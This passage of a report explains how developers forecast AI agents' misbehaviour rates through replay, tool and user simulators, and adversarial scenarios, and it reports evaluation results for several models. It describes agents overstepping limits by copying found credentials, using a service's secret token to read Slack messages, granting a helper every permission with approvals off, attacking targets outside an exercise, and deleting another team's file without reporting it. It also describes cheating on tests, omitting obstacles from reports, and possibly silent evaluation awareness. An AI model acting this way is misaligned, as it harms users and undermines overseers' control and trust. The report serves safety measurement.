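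- Environment error compares 5.4 → 5.4 with GPT-5.4's real rate. The model and its traffic are the same, so a gap points to the simulation.
- Prefix error compares 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4. The model and the simulation are the same, so a gap points to the conversations.
- Full error compares 5.4 → 5.2 with GPT-5.4's real rate. This is the error that a forecaster would actually make.

If each comparison is written as a ratio, the first two multiply to give the third:

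(5.4 → 5.2) / real = [(5.4 → 5.2) / (5.4 → 5.4)] × [(5.4 → 5.4) / real]

The errors can therefore cancel. If the old conversations doubled a forecast and the simulation halved it, the forecast would be right by luck.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5, compared with 21 in practice. The suspected main cause is that the replies were generated through a different pipeline from the one that serves real users, which has since been corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search or a file may return something different by the time of the replay. The problem is greater for coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one task.

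The study's most direct evidence on whether a predecessor's traffic can stand in for its successor's comes from comparing GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 conversations. The rates did not differ by much more than a factor of 2.5 in any of the 20 categories. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January and the GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March, so the comparison covers both a change of model and several weeks of drift.

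However, this measure reflects a change in situations only if the change affects how often the model fails. If a hazard became ten times as common but GPT-5.4 always handled it well, the prefix error would not change. The prefixes also contain the model's own earlier replies, so some of the difference may come from GPT-5.4 steering conversations differently.

The retrospective results suggest that larger shifts are possible. When GPT-5.2 replied to GPT-5.1's conversations, the graders flagged 37.8 replies per 100,000 for sexual content, fewer than GPT-5.1's simulated rate of 56.2. Replay therefore forecast a fall, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Among the 13 large changes, this was the only one for which replay forecast the wrong direction. Another run, which appears to replay GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, gave 100.3, close to the real rate. If so, GPT-5.2 was less prone than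 GPT-5.1 to produce sexual content in the same conversations, but its users' conversations led to it more often. For violent wrongdoing, the same two replays of GPT-5.2 gave 6.2 and 26.2, against a real rate of 24.9. That would be a prefix error of about a factor of four, unless something else changed between the runs.

Rates also change while the same model is in service. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for the models before GPT-5.4 and found that the median variation within a deployment was greater than the median change from one deployment to the next, although the change between deployments was greater for the categories that varied most. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) during these periods, so users' behaviour may explain only part of the variation. Even so, a developer can't treat the old model's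 rate as fixed. Williams and colleagues had sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

All of these results come from successive chat models in one series. Williams and colleagues warn against reading these results as evidence that replay still works after "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do. Old conversations can't show what people would have asked for if the model had been able to do it, and this problem becomes more serious when an agent gains new tools.

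### Misbehaviour that nobody has listed

A forecast covers only the categories on the list, so the audit in the third step matters as much as the counts. The authors know of only one significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT over the period, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. The authors call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

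For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. They calculated this threshold by assuming that the audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 sampled conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

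The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new. The rule of three would give a much tighter upper bound for the same sample, about 0.0004%, but it applies only when a tester already knows what to look for and can recognise a single case. The guarantee depends on the audit catching everything that appears ten times, and calculator hacking is the only example that tests this. Rarer hazards need other methods, such as oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

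### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

To check replay for evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports that it did the same for 5.1% of replayed conversations. For standard tests of ability and alignment, the share was between 98.9% and 100%.

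Standard tests were often easy to spot from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, people were trying out its abilities or getting help with schoolwork.

The team also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was being tested. The model explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 0.018% of cases in real traffic, and in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests. It reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in 0.12% of real cases and in 62% to 76% of those tests. On all three measures, the rate in replay was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

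This is good evidence that replayed chats look real to the model. But the experiment tested GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies, and the experiment doesn't show whether the new model would notice this.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats released. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

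Predictions based on WildChat had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent OpenAI traffic. They also correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When it was hidden from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour was 3.1 instead of 2.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

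An error of 2.44 is surprisingly small for conversations that were two to three years old, but the average conceals large differences between kinds of behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents, including lying about tools and promising background work, as in the rest. This was so even though the real rates came from ChatGPT, where agent-like use is far less common than in Codex. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such conversations give a model few opportunities to misreport a long piece of work.

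The WildChat rates were better for ranking models than these errors might suggest. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models within each category by their real rates and again by their WildChat rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Old conversations can thus show which model fails more often, but not how often either will fail in use. That frequency is harder for an agent developer to estimate, and a public collection of chats is a poor source for it.

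### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI continued to publish chat forecasts in the GPT-5.5 card, where it predicted that about 56 of every 100,000 replies from the model would break its harassment policy. It called the pipeline experimental and said that replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own traffic had shown that the estimates sometimes had significant biases.

Three months later, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to replay GPT-5.5's conversations and forecast 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000, about a sixth of its forecast for GPT-5.5. The company found no significant change in harassment when it compared simulations of the two models under the new procedure, so most of the drop must come from how it measured violations. The difference between the two forecasts suggests why OpenAI could not check the GPT-5.5 forecasts afterwards.

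OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 would produce about as much forbidden content overall as its predecessor. It found two statistically significant changes: sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. However, it used a lenient threshold (p < 0.1) and did not correct for testing many categories. With ten categories, up to one apparent change would be expected by chance.

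The simulation itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2, and most of the larger differences were in rare categories where noise could explain them. This figure covers only environment error. Any change in what users asked of GPT-5.6 after launch can be measured only with the new model's real traffic.

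OpenAI's next card, for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, was a natural place to report that measurement, but its section on forbidden content has neither a new chat forecast nor a check of the GPT-5.6 forecast. OpenAI instead used replay there to forecast misbehaviour in its own staff's coding tasks.

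## Replaying agent tasks with simulated tools

To replay a coding task, a developer has to reproduce both the conversation and the environment the agent depends on, including its files and servers. Much of that environment will have changed since the original run, and Williams and colleagues note that rebuilding it exactly may be infeasible. Connecting the new agent to live systems would avoid this problem, but the agent could then leak data or make damaging changes during the test, causing the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

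Their solution is a *tool simulator*, a second language model that writes the response each tool call would have produced. The agent sees what looks like real command output, and no outside system changes. Earlier researchers had used language models this way to test agents in invented scenarios. Williams and colleagues applied the idea to recorded tasks from OpenAI staff who use Codex, partly because a company needs to assess the risks of using a new model internally and partly because coding agents' tasks are especially hard to replay.

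### What the simulator has to work with

A language model that sees only a command has to guess the result. The team gave the simulator four aids:

- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result. If the call is merely similar, it can adapt that result.
- **The codebase as it was at the time.** The simulator has a copy in a container, an isolated environment where it can run commands that don't need a network and return their true output. The copy includes files that the user had not yet put under version control.
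- **A database of past tool calls and responses.** These come from other conversations and show what a given tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services and connectors**, which link an agent to other applications. The simulator can look up what a call would probably have returned, but cannot change anything.

The virtual-machine case shows the limits of these aids. Suppose a developer replays the request to delete machines 1, 2 and 3, and the new agent starts by listing the machines. If it runs the same command as GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulator can return the same result, with the three names missing. If it searches somewhere Sol did not, the simulator has to consult the live service, which may have changed since, or make up a plausible list. An invented list that contains machines 1, 2 and 3 would remove the hazard, and the replay would record a routine deletion.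 The simulator therefore affects both how often hazardous situations arise in the replay and how the agent responds to them.

Error messages matter for the same reason. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour, so a simulator whose tools always work would make an agent look safer than it is. The original run helps because it records failures, such as a service being briefly unavailable. It helps less on tasks where the new agent takes a very different path from its predecessor, and the old agent's record is also least informative about those tasks.

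### How realistic the simulated runs are

The team tested the simulator on roughly 120,000 Codex tasks, drawn at random from those with a complete record of the code. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the shared prefix and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. A judge that can't tell them apart will pick the simulated one half the time. Giving the simulator all four aids raised the share of simulated picks from 11.6% to 49.5%. Each aid the team tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

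For later models, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and the simulated run won less often. One way to interpret these scores is to assume that the judge recognises the real run with certainty in a share d of the pairs and guesses in the rest. The simulated run then wins in (1 − d)/2 of all pairs, so d is 1 minus twice its win rate.

| Model replayed | Judge | Simulated run picked as real | Implied share of pairs the judge recognises |
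|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without the aids | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, with all four aids | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% | 15% |

Sol is a stronger model than GPT-5.4 and may notice more, so the drop after GPT-5.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the simulator got worse. The 49.5% may also make the simulator look better than it is, because the team had AI agents tune its prompt against this judge over eight rounds, alternately improving the simulator and the judge.

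The two continuations can also differ in more than their tool responses. In the first test, GPT-5.4 produced the real run and GPT-5.5 the simulated one, so the judge could have told them apart by differences between the models, which would make the simulator look worse than it is.

The simulator could have a good win rate overall and still be unrealistic in hazardous tasks, which matter most. These tasks are so rare that even a complete failure of realism in them would barely change the win rate. The simulator has the least information to work from when an agent does something its predecessor didn't do, and this is more likely to be the case for an unauthorised deletion than for a routine test of the code.

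### The forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Realistic simulator output is useful for forecasting only if the replays also give accurate misbehaviour rates. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 replay internal coding tasks with the simulator, and the rates in each category were similar to those in real internal use. They also published replay forecasts for GPT-5.5, but did not publish rates from its later use for comparison.

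The closest thing to such a comparison came with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. In replay, Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then reported "increases of similar magnitude" from monitoring its staff's real use of Sol, so replay had correctly predicted the direction of the change and apparently its rough size.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI describes the agreement in one sentence and doesn't state the monitored rates. Some of the prefixes also came from staff who were already using a near-final version of Sol, so the tasks partly reflected how people use the new agent. Many developers would lack this advantage. The same monitor probably labelled both the simulated and the real runs, so its errors could affect both results even if they agree.

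OpenAI suspects that the increase came partly from Sol being more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts, the settings where a model thinks longest before it acts. OpenAI's staff use these settings widely. The company also found that the effect could be stronger when the system prompt told the agent to keep going. Customers who use other settings and prompts might therefore see a different failure rate on the same tasks.

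They may also meet different situations. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked Sol to keep a data pipeline running, and a remote job could not read its files. Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to the other machine and restarted the job, all without the user's authorisation. How often an agent gets that opportunity depends on how many credentials people leave within its reach, which probably varies a lot between companies. This is one reason OpenAI warned, and warned again for Astra, against treating its staff's results as a measure of safety outside the company.

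### The forecast for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published counts for GPT-6 Astra. It ran each model in the real Codex software with that model's own system prompt, and used only tasks whose conversation and workspace it could restore. This selection probably under-represents work that happens mostly outside a code repository, such as changes to cloud services, where some of the worst accidents are possible.

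The counts were small: 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in the same 54,218 tasks. If the flags are Poisson counts, meaning that they occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval for Astra's count is about 24 to 48, or 0.043% to 0.088% of tasks. Sol's is about 57 to 92, or 0.106% to 0.169%. For the ratio of the two, the standard error on a logarithmic scale is

√(1/34 + 1/73) ≈ 0.21

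which gives a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.70 around the observed ratio of 0.47. Astra's reduction in severe flags was thus somewhere between 30% and 69%, with 53% as the best estimate. Giving both models the same tasks should make the true interval somewhat narrower, while repeated habits and shared codebases among OpenAI's staff should make it wider.

These intervals account only for chance variation. At such low rates, false alarms can also distort the estimates. A monitor that wrongly flagged one clean task in 1,600 would produce about 34 flags from errors alone. If 15 of each model's flags were false, the real cases would number 19 and 58, and the reduction would be 67%. Astra would still have the lower rate, but the estimate of that rate would be nearly twice as high as it should be.

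The sample is also too small to support firm conclusions about particular hazards. Astra's severe flags average about three for each of OpenAI's 11 categories. Neither model drew a flag at severity 4. Even if the monitor misses nothing, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one severity-4 case in 18,000 tasks, or roughly 550 a day at ten million tasks a day.

Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, but Astra drew more flags for searching for credentials. This could affect the frequency of hazardous situations as well as the failure rate, because an agent that looks for credentials more often will more often have one it could misuse. In one of the severe cases, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra looked through a running service's settings, found its secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that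 service. Replay with tools can capture such hazards, which the new agent creates for itself, but replaying a chat reply without tools cannot.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite ranking on a different kind of task. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which language models simulated an entire cybersecurity exercise. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

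Both rankings can be correct. A sample of ordinary coding tasks probably contains few exercises like AISI's, so a high failure rate on those exercises would hardly affect the total. How much such tasks contribute to real harm depends on how often users set them and leave the limits unclear, and a replay of OpenAI staff's work can't measure how often other people do this.

### Whether the agent recognises the simulation

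In chat replay, GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness at rates close to those in real use. But in coding, written signs of awareness were more common in replay than in the original traffic. They appeared in 0.76% of the original traffic, while the replay rates were 2.8% for Sol and 9.6% for Astra, about 4 and 13 times as high.

OpenAI points out a flaw in the comparison. Several models produced the original traffic, and Astra may mention tests more often than those models, even in real work. OpenAI therefore considers the judge's 42.6% more informative. It also measured how often models reason about being graded or monitored, and found almost identical rates in real use and in simulation. That rate was higher than in its earlier measurement for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI took as a sign that the conversations themselves had changed.

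Critics of the card object that the judge was Sol. Astra may recognise simulated runs that Sol misses, because it is more capable and can also probe its surroundings while it works. They suggest having Sol replay its own real tasks and asking Astra to spot the simulated runs. This would test Astra's ability to recognise a simulation and would not require real Astra traffic, of which there was still little.

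Critics also worry that a model may recognize an evaluation without saying so in writing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, "including silently". OpenAI has a partial answer, which is that a 57% reduction remained after it excluded tasks with voiced awareness. The counts are too small to distinguish 57% from 53%, so voiced awareness does not explain the drop, but silent awareness still could.

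To explain the observed drop, Astra would have to suspect a test in 53% of the tasks where it would otherwise have drawn a severe flag. This assumes that it is as prone to severe misbehaviour as Sol when it believes a task is real, and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. The 53% is more than five times the rate at which Astra voiced suspicion across all tasks, which makes the critics' explanation of silent awareness harder to accept. It doesn't rule it out, since a task with an exposed password or an easily bypassed safeguard may look much more like a test than ordinary work does.

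A model's belief that it is in a simulation could also bias the forecast upwards. OpenAI notes that a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. In AISI's tests, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies, but still carried out attacks. AISI could not tell how much this suspicion influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, such tests overstate how often it would attack in real use.

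OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, though the newer one was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Because the newer model showed more signs of awareness, its similar scores are weaker evidence that it would behave similarly in real use.

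### What a replay of the final turn leaves out

OpenAI's coding replays cover only the agent's last turn, which is everything it does after the user's final message. That turn may contain many tool calls, so it can involve much more work than a chat reply. But the predecessor handled all the earlier turns, including choosing the plan and setting up the workspace, and the new agent might have handled them differently. If it were more careful, it might have asked about an ambiguous name earlier and never reached the hazard, or if it were more ambitious, it might already have changed systems that its predecessor left alone.

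The rate is also lower than the rate for a whole task. If each task had five turns, and each turn had an independent 0.063% chance of a severe flag, as Astra's did, about 0.31% of tasks would contain at least one. The real figure could be higher or lower, because last turns aren't typical. Some users stop when the work is done, and others because something has gone wrong.

Some harm happens only after the turn ends. One user asked Astra for an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks and merge the changes once they met the required conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission across its chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions and put it on a schedule. The monitor flagged this as severe, but the replay could not show what the helper would do in the following weeks, or how often it would meet situations where those permissions were dangerous.

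As in chat, the replay leaves out the user's response. In the virtual-machine case, Sol stopped after the user objected, so the damage depended partly on how soon the user noticed. Some users would have been away from their desks, and others would have told the agent to carry on. To continue a replay past the end of the turn, a developer needs another model to play the user.

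## Simulated users and invented scenarios

A *user simulator* is a model that plays the user. It is especially useful for a product without a predecessor, such as a company's first agent for managing small shops' servers, because the company has no logs of what users ask such an agent to do.

### Building a simulated population

A developer builds and runs a simulated population in five steps:

1. The developer lists types of user, such as an experienced administrator and a shop owner who has never typed a command, and writes goals for each.
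2. It assigns each type and goal a share of the tasks.
3. A language model plays the user, working from the goal and a description of the person.
4. A second model, or a test copy of the real software, supplies the environment, including the tools' responses.
5. The agent does the work, and a grader labels the hazardous situations and failures in the transcripts.

Two projects from 2024 popularised the main parts of this approach. ToolEmu used simulated tools to look for risky behaviour. τ-bench used a language model to play the customers of an airline and an online shop. Each simulated customer has a goal, such as returning part of an order, and the agent has to meet it by changing a database while following the company's rules.

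The assumed shares can matter more than anything that happens in the simulation. Suppose experienced administrators ask to delete a machine that the agent can't find in 0.1% of their tasks, and shop owners do so in 2%, because they misremember names. If shop owners account for a share w of all tasks, the situation frequency is

0.1% × (1 − w) + 2% × w

This comes to 0.29% if w is 10%, and 1.05%, or 3.6 times as high, if w is 50%. Simulating another million tasks would make the 0.1% and the 2% more precise, but it wouldn't help estimate the share w, which requires evidence from outside the simulation.

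The share w also has to be measured in tasks, not people. If half of the users are shop owners, but each administrator assigns five times as many tasks as each shop owner, w is only about 17% and the frequency is 0.42%.

The rates within each type are also unreliable, because they depend on how the model plays the user. If the simulated shop owner always gave the right name, the 2% rate would fall to zero.

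### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people role-play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 different user simulators. The agent failed 36.4% of the tasks with people and 22.2% with the most lenient simulator, which therefore understated the failure rate by a factor of 1.6. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators also understated it.

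The researchers describe the simulated version as an "easy mode". About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to include more details in each message and were less likely to complain when a conversation went badly.

For hazards like the missing machines, this probably makes a simulated frequency too low. An agent doesn't have to guess which order a customer means if the customer volunteers the full order number, but it may have to choose among several if the customer only writes "cancel my job". The size of this bias is unknown because Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured success at customer service, not how often hazards arose. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, which could create ambiguity that real users would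 not.

Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user ran in even steps from 0% to 100%, with an average of 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%. The two averages were close because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it always failed with the simulated user, but with only 39.0% of people on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

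Chance may explain some of the first gap. Each task had only five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. The second gap is harder to explain by chance, because the average across all of τ-bench's shopping tasks was above 60%. However, each difficulty level contained only three tasks.

The choice of user simulator also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the user, the agent's success rate across all 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

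Some groups fared much worse than the simulation suggested. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English speakers. The gap for young participants in India was 18.9 points, the same as for young speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a developer's simulated users all write like speakers of Standard American English, the average gives no weight to other groups, however many of them use the product.

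Simulated users behave differently from real ones even when they are given real users' goals. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 WildChat conversations and gave it to 24 simulators. They used a language model to describe how each real or simulated user behaved, and sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. They then compared how often each cluster occurred, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For coding conversations, the divergence between two sets of real users was 0.028, while the divergence between real users and the closest simulator was 0.246. For writing conversations, the figures were 0.020 and 0.411.

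The simulators resembled real users relatively closely in what they asked for and what background they gave, but less closely in style and in the moves they made in a conversation. This is mildly encouraging because many hazards depend on the request. However, the simulators were given real users' goals, and a developer with a new product has to invent the goals too.

### Calibrating a simulator to real users

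A better prompt is the easiest fix, but it may not work. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told one simulator how people had behaved in their study and ran it on 50 tasks. Some features of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the gap between simulated and real success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

Other researchers have trained simulators on real users' messages. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), these more realistic simulators substantially lower assistants' apparent performance, because overly cooperative ones had masked the assistants' weaknesses. But a simulator that fits one kind of traffic may fit another badly. One of these trained models, UserLM-8b, was the closest of the 24 simulators to real users on WildChat writing tasks, partly because it had trained on WildChat.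 On τ-bench it scored 62.0 for resemblance to people, well below the best simulator's 76.0, and it sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Another, HumanLM-opinion, nearly matched the best simulator on WildChat coding but scored only 46.9 on τ-bench. So a developer can't calibrate a simulator on chat logs and assume that it will behave like an agent's users.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares simulators' outcomes with those of real users, including the types of failure. Its calibrated simulators reproduced individual users' failure types best when GPT or Gemini played the user. When Llama played the user, an uncalibrated simulator came closest to the human success rate of 61%.

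Mehri and colleagues found that a mixture of two simulators with complementary behavior came closer to real users than either did alone. But agreement among several simulators doesn't make a result trustworthy, because they often share the same errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared the answers with real surveys. All six models shared 58% of the variance in the errors, and disagreement between them can't reveal that part.

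Zerhoudi removed some of the models' shared error using human data from other countries. For each question, he measured the models' average bias in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. An agent developer could similarly compare simulated and real users of an existing product, then use the difference to correct estimates for the new one. That would require more extrapolation than Zerhoudi's correction, because his survey questions were the same in every country.

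About two-thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's estimate from another's. The average error was still 16.6 points for differences between countries, compared with 19.9 for single countries. In the same way, a simulator that is too polite to every agent may still rank two agents correctly while getting both rates wrong. A simulator that responds more favorably to one agent's style would introduce an error that doesn't cancel.

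Checks of simulator quality can miss defects in simulated users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten defects in simulated users, including changed goals, forgotten constraints, approval of broken work and favouritism towards one agent. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected five or six of the ten, and none detected the favouritism. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users instructed to accept broken work than for those without that instruction.

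The team's measures caught all ten defects, although the same researchers chose both the defects and the measures. The measures test whether simulated users rank agents correctly, whether as a group they behave like real users, and whether each one keeps the goal, constraints and manner of the person it represents. When the team tested six simulators on 351 recorded sessions, no simulator came first on all three. One built from profiles of individual users resembled people most closely, but another ranked the agents better. Resemblance probably matters more for estimating hazards, because a simulator can rank agents correctly without producing realistic requests.

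### Tests built to provoke failure

The simulations described so far are meant to represent use. Developers also write scenarios to make an agent fail, and the resulting percentages look similar but don't estimate how often it will fail in use. In OpenAI's mock workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol had a misaligned outcome in 18.8% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. With the default policy on asking for approval, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%. OpenAI calls these tests "intentionally adversarial", and each one contains both an opportunity for harm and a safe way to finish.

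OpenAI decided how often the opportunities for misalignment arose, so neither Sol's 18.8% nor Astra's 3.4% is a deployment rate. If one task in 500 at a real workplace is as hazardous as these tests, Sol would cause about 38 misaligned outcomes per 100,000 tasks and Astra about 7. At a workplace where one task in 20 is that hazardous, the figures would be about 940 and 170. Astra at the second workplace would therefore cause more than four times as many misaligned outcomes as Sol at the first.

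The size of the improvement also depends on the mix of tests. With the approval policy in place, Astra's rate of unauthorised messages to outsiders was a sixth of Sol's (1.4% against 8.4%), but its rate of leaking data was about half of Sol's (4.5% against 8.8%). A company that mostly worries about leaks should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the overall one.

Selection can also exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI tests its models in long conversations about mental health with realistic but adversarial simulated users. It built these tests around cases that existing models handled poorly, so a new model that failed equally often overall, but in different cases, would look better than its predecessor on them.

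The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a public test of how often agents cheat on ordinary-looking tasks. The company's researchers wrote 25 scenarios, and an agent's score is the average share of runs in which it cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

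Scores for the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents differ greatly in how they behave when the opportunity to cheat arises, but the scores don't measure how often they would cheat on real users' tasks, because the average gives each scenario a weight of 4% whether real users would create it every day or once a decade. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1%. The scores are also uncertain because there are so few scenarios, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

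A different set of scenarios can give a different rate. On CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the same Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both figures can be accurate because each applies only to its own tasks and instructions. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating.

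Agents also cheat in tests not designed to tempt them. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI looked for cheating in evaluations where models had not been prompted to cheat. Using these evaluations avoids some of the selection in purpose-built traps, but the tasks are still tests, not a sample of users' work. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

### Generating scenarios and anchoring the mix

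Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues mention two systems from 2026. SWE-DIVE turns existing coding tests into longer sessions in which a simulated user responds to the agent's messages and code changes. Cowork-Gym generates whole working environments that persist through a task, with a simulated user who can inspect the files.

A developer could use such a generator to vary the shared-storage scenario: the file's owner is on holiday, two files have nearly the same name, or the disk is so full that other work has stopped. A thousand variants would show which details make the agent careless, and some might expose a hazard that no reviewer had thought of. But they would not show how often real users create these situations. If 300 of a thousand generated scenarios involve shared storage, that number reflects the generator's prompt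 and training, not how common shared storage is in real companies.

Likewise, a whole simulated population can supply failure rates within situations and reveal new situations, but it can estimate how often they occur only if its mix of users is based on outside evidence. That evidence can be simple. In the server example, suppose the developer asks 200 people on the waiting list who they are and what they would delegate, and finds that shop owners would assign 60 of the first 200 tasks. That puts w at 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 37%, and the situation frequency at 0.67%, with a range of about 0.56% to 0.80%. Before the survey, the situation frequency could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 2%.

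The narrower range still depends on the assumptions that simulated shop owners misremember names as often as real ones do and that the waiting list resembles the eventual customers. Old support tickets could help check the first assumption, because they record what people called their machines when they asked a human administrator for help. The range also leaves out any kind of customer missing from both the waiting list and the simulation, such as a reseller who manages hundreds of shops through one account.

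## Pilots, limited previews and use inside the company

Pilot participants set their own tasks and give the agent access to their own files and accounts, so any hazardous situations the agent meets are real. But the group is small, and developers usually don't choose it to represent future customers.

### From staff to the public

Developers typically widen access in four stages, and what they can record changes along the way:

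| Stage | Typical users | What the developer can record |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Engineers and researchers at the company | Whole runs, including the agent's written reasoning, and interviews with the people involved |
| Trusted testers | Selected organisations or experts | Detailed reports, and logs where the testers agree to share them |
| Limited preview | Volunteers from a waiting list | Tool calls, approvals and refusals, complaints |
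| Gradual rollout | A growing share of customers | Monitor flags and rates, compared with the old agent's |

The launch of GPT-6 Astra followed most of this sequence. OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. It restricted their use at first, then offered them more widely inside the company as coding agents. A monitor checked every run that used tools and paged people who could stop the work. OpenAI later based its monitor for outside customers on this one.

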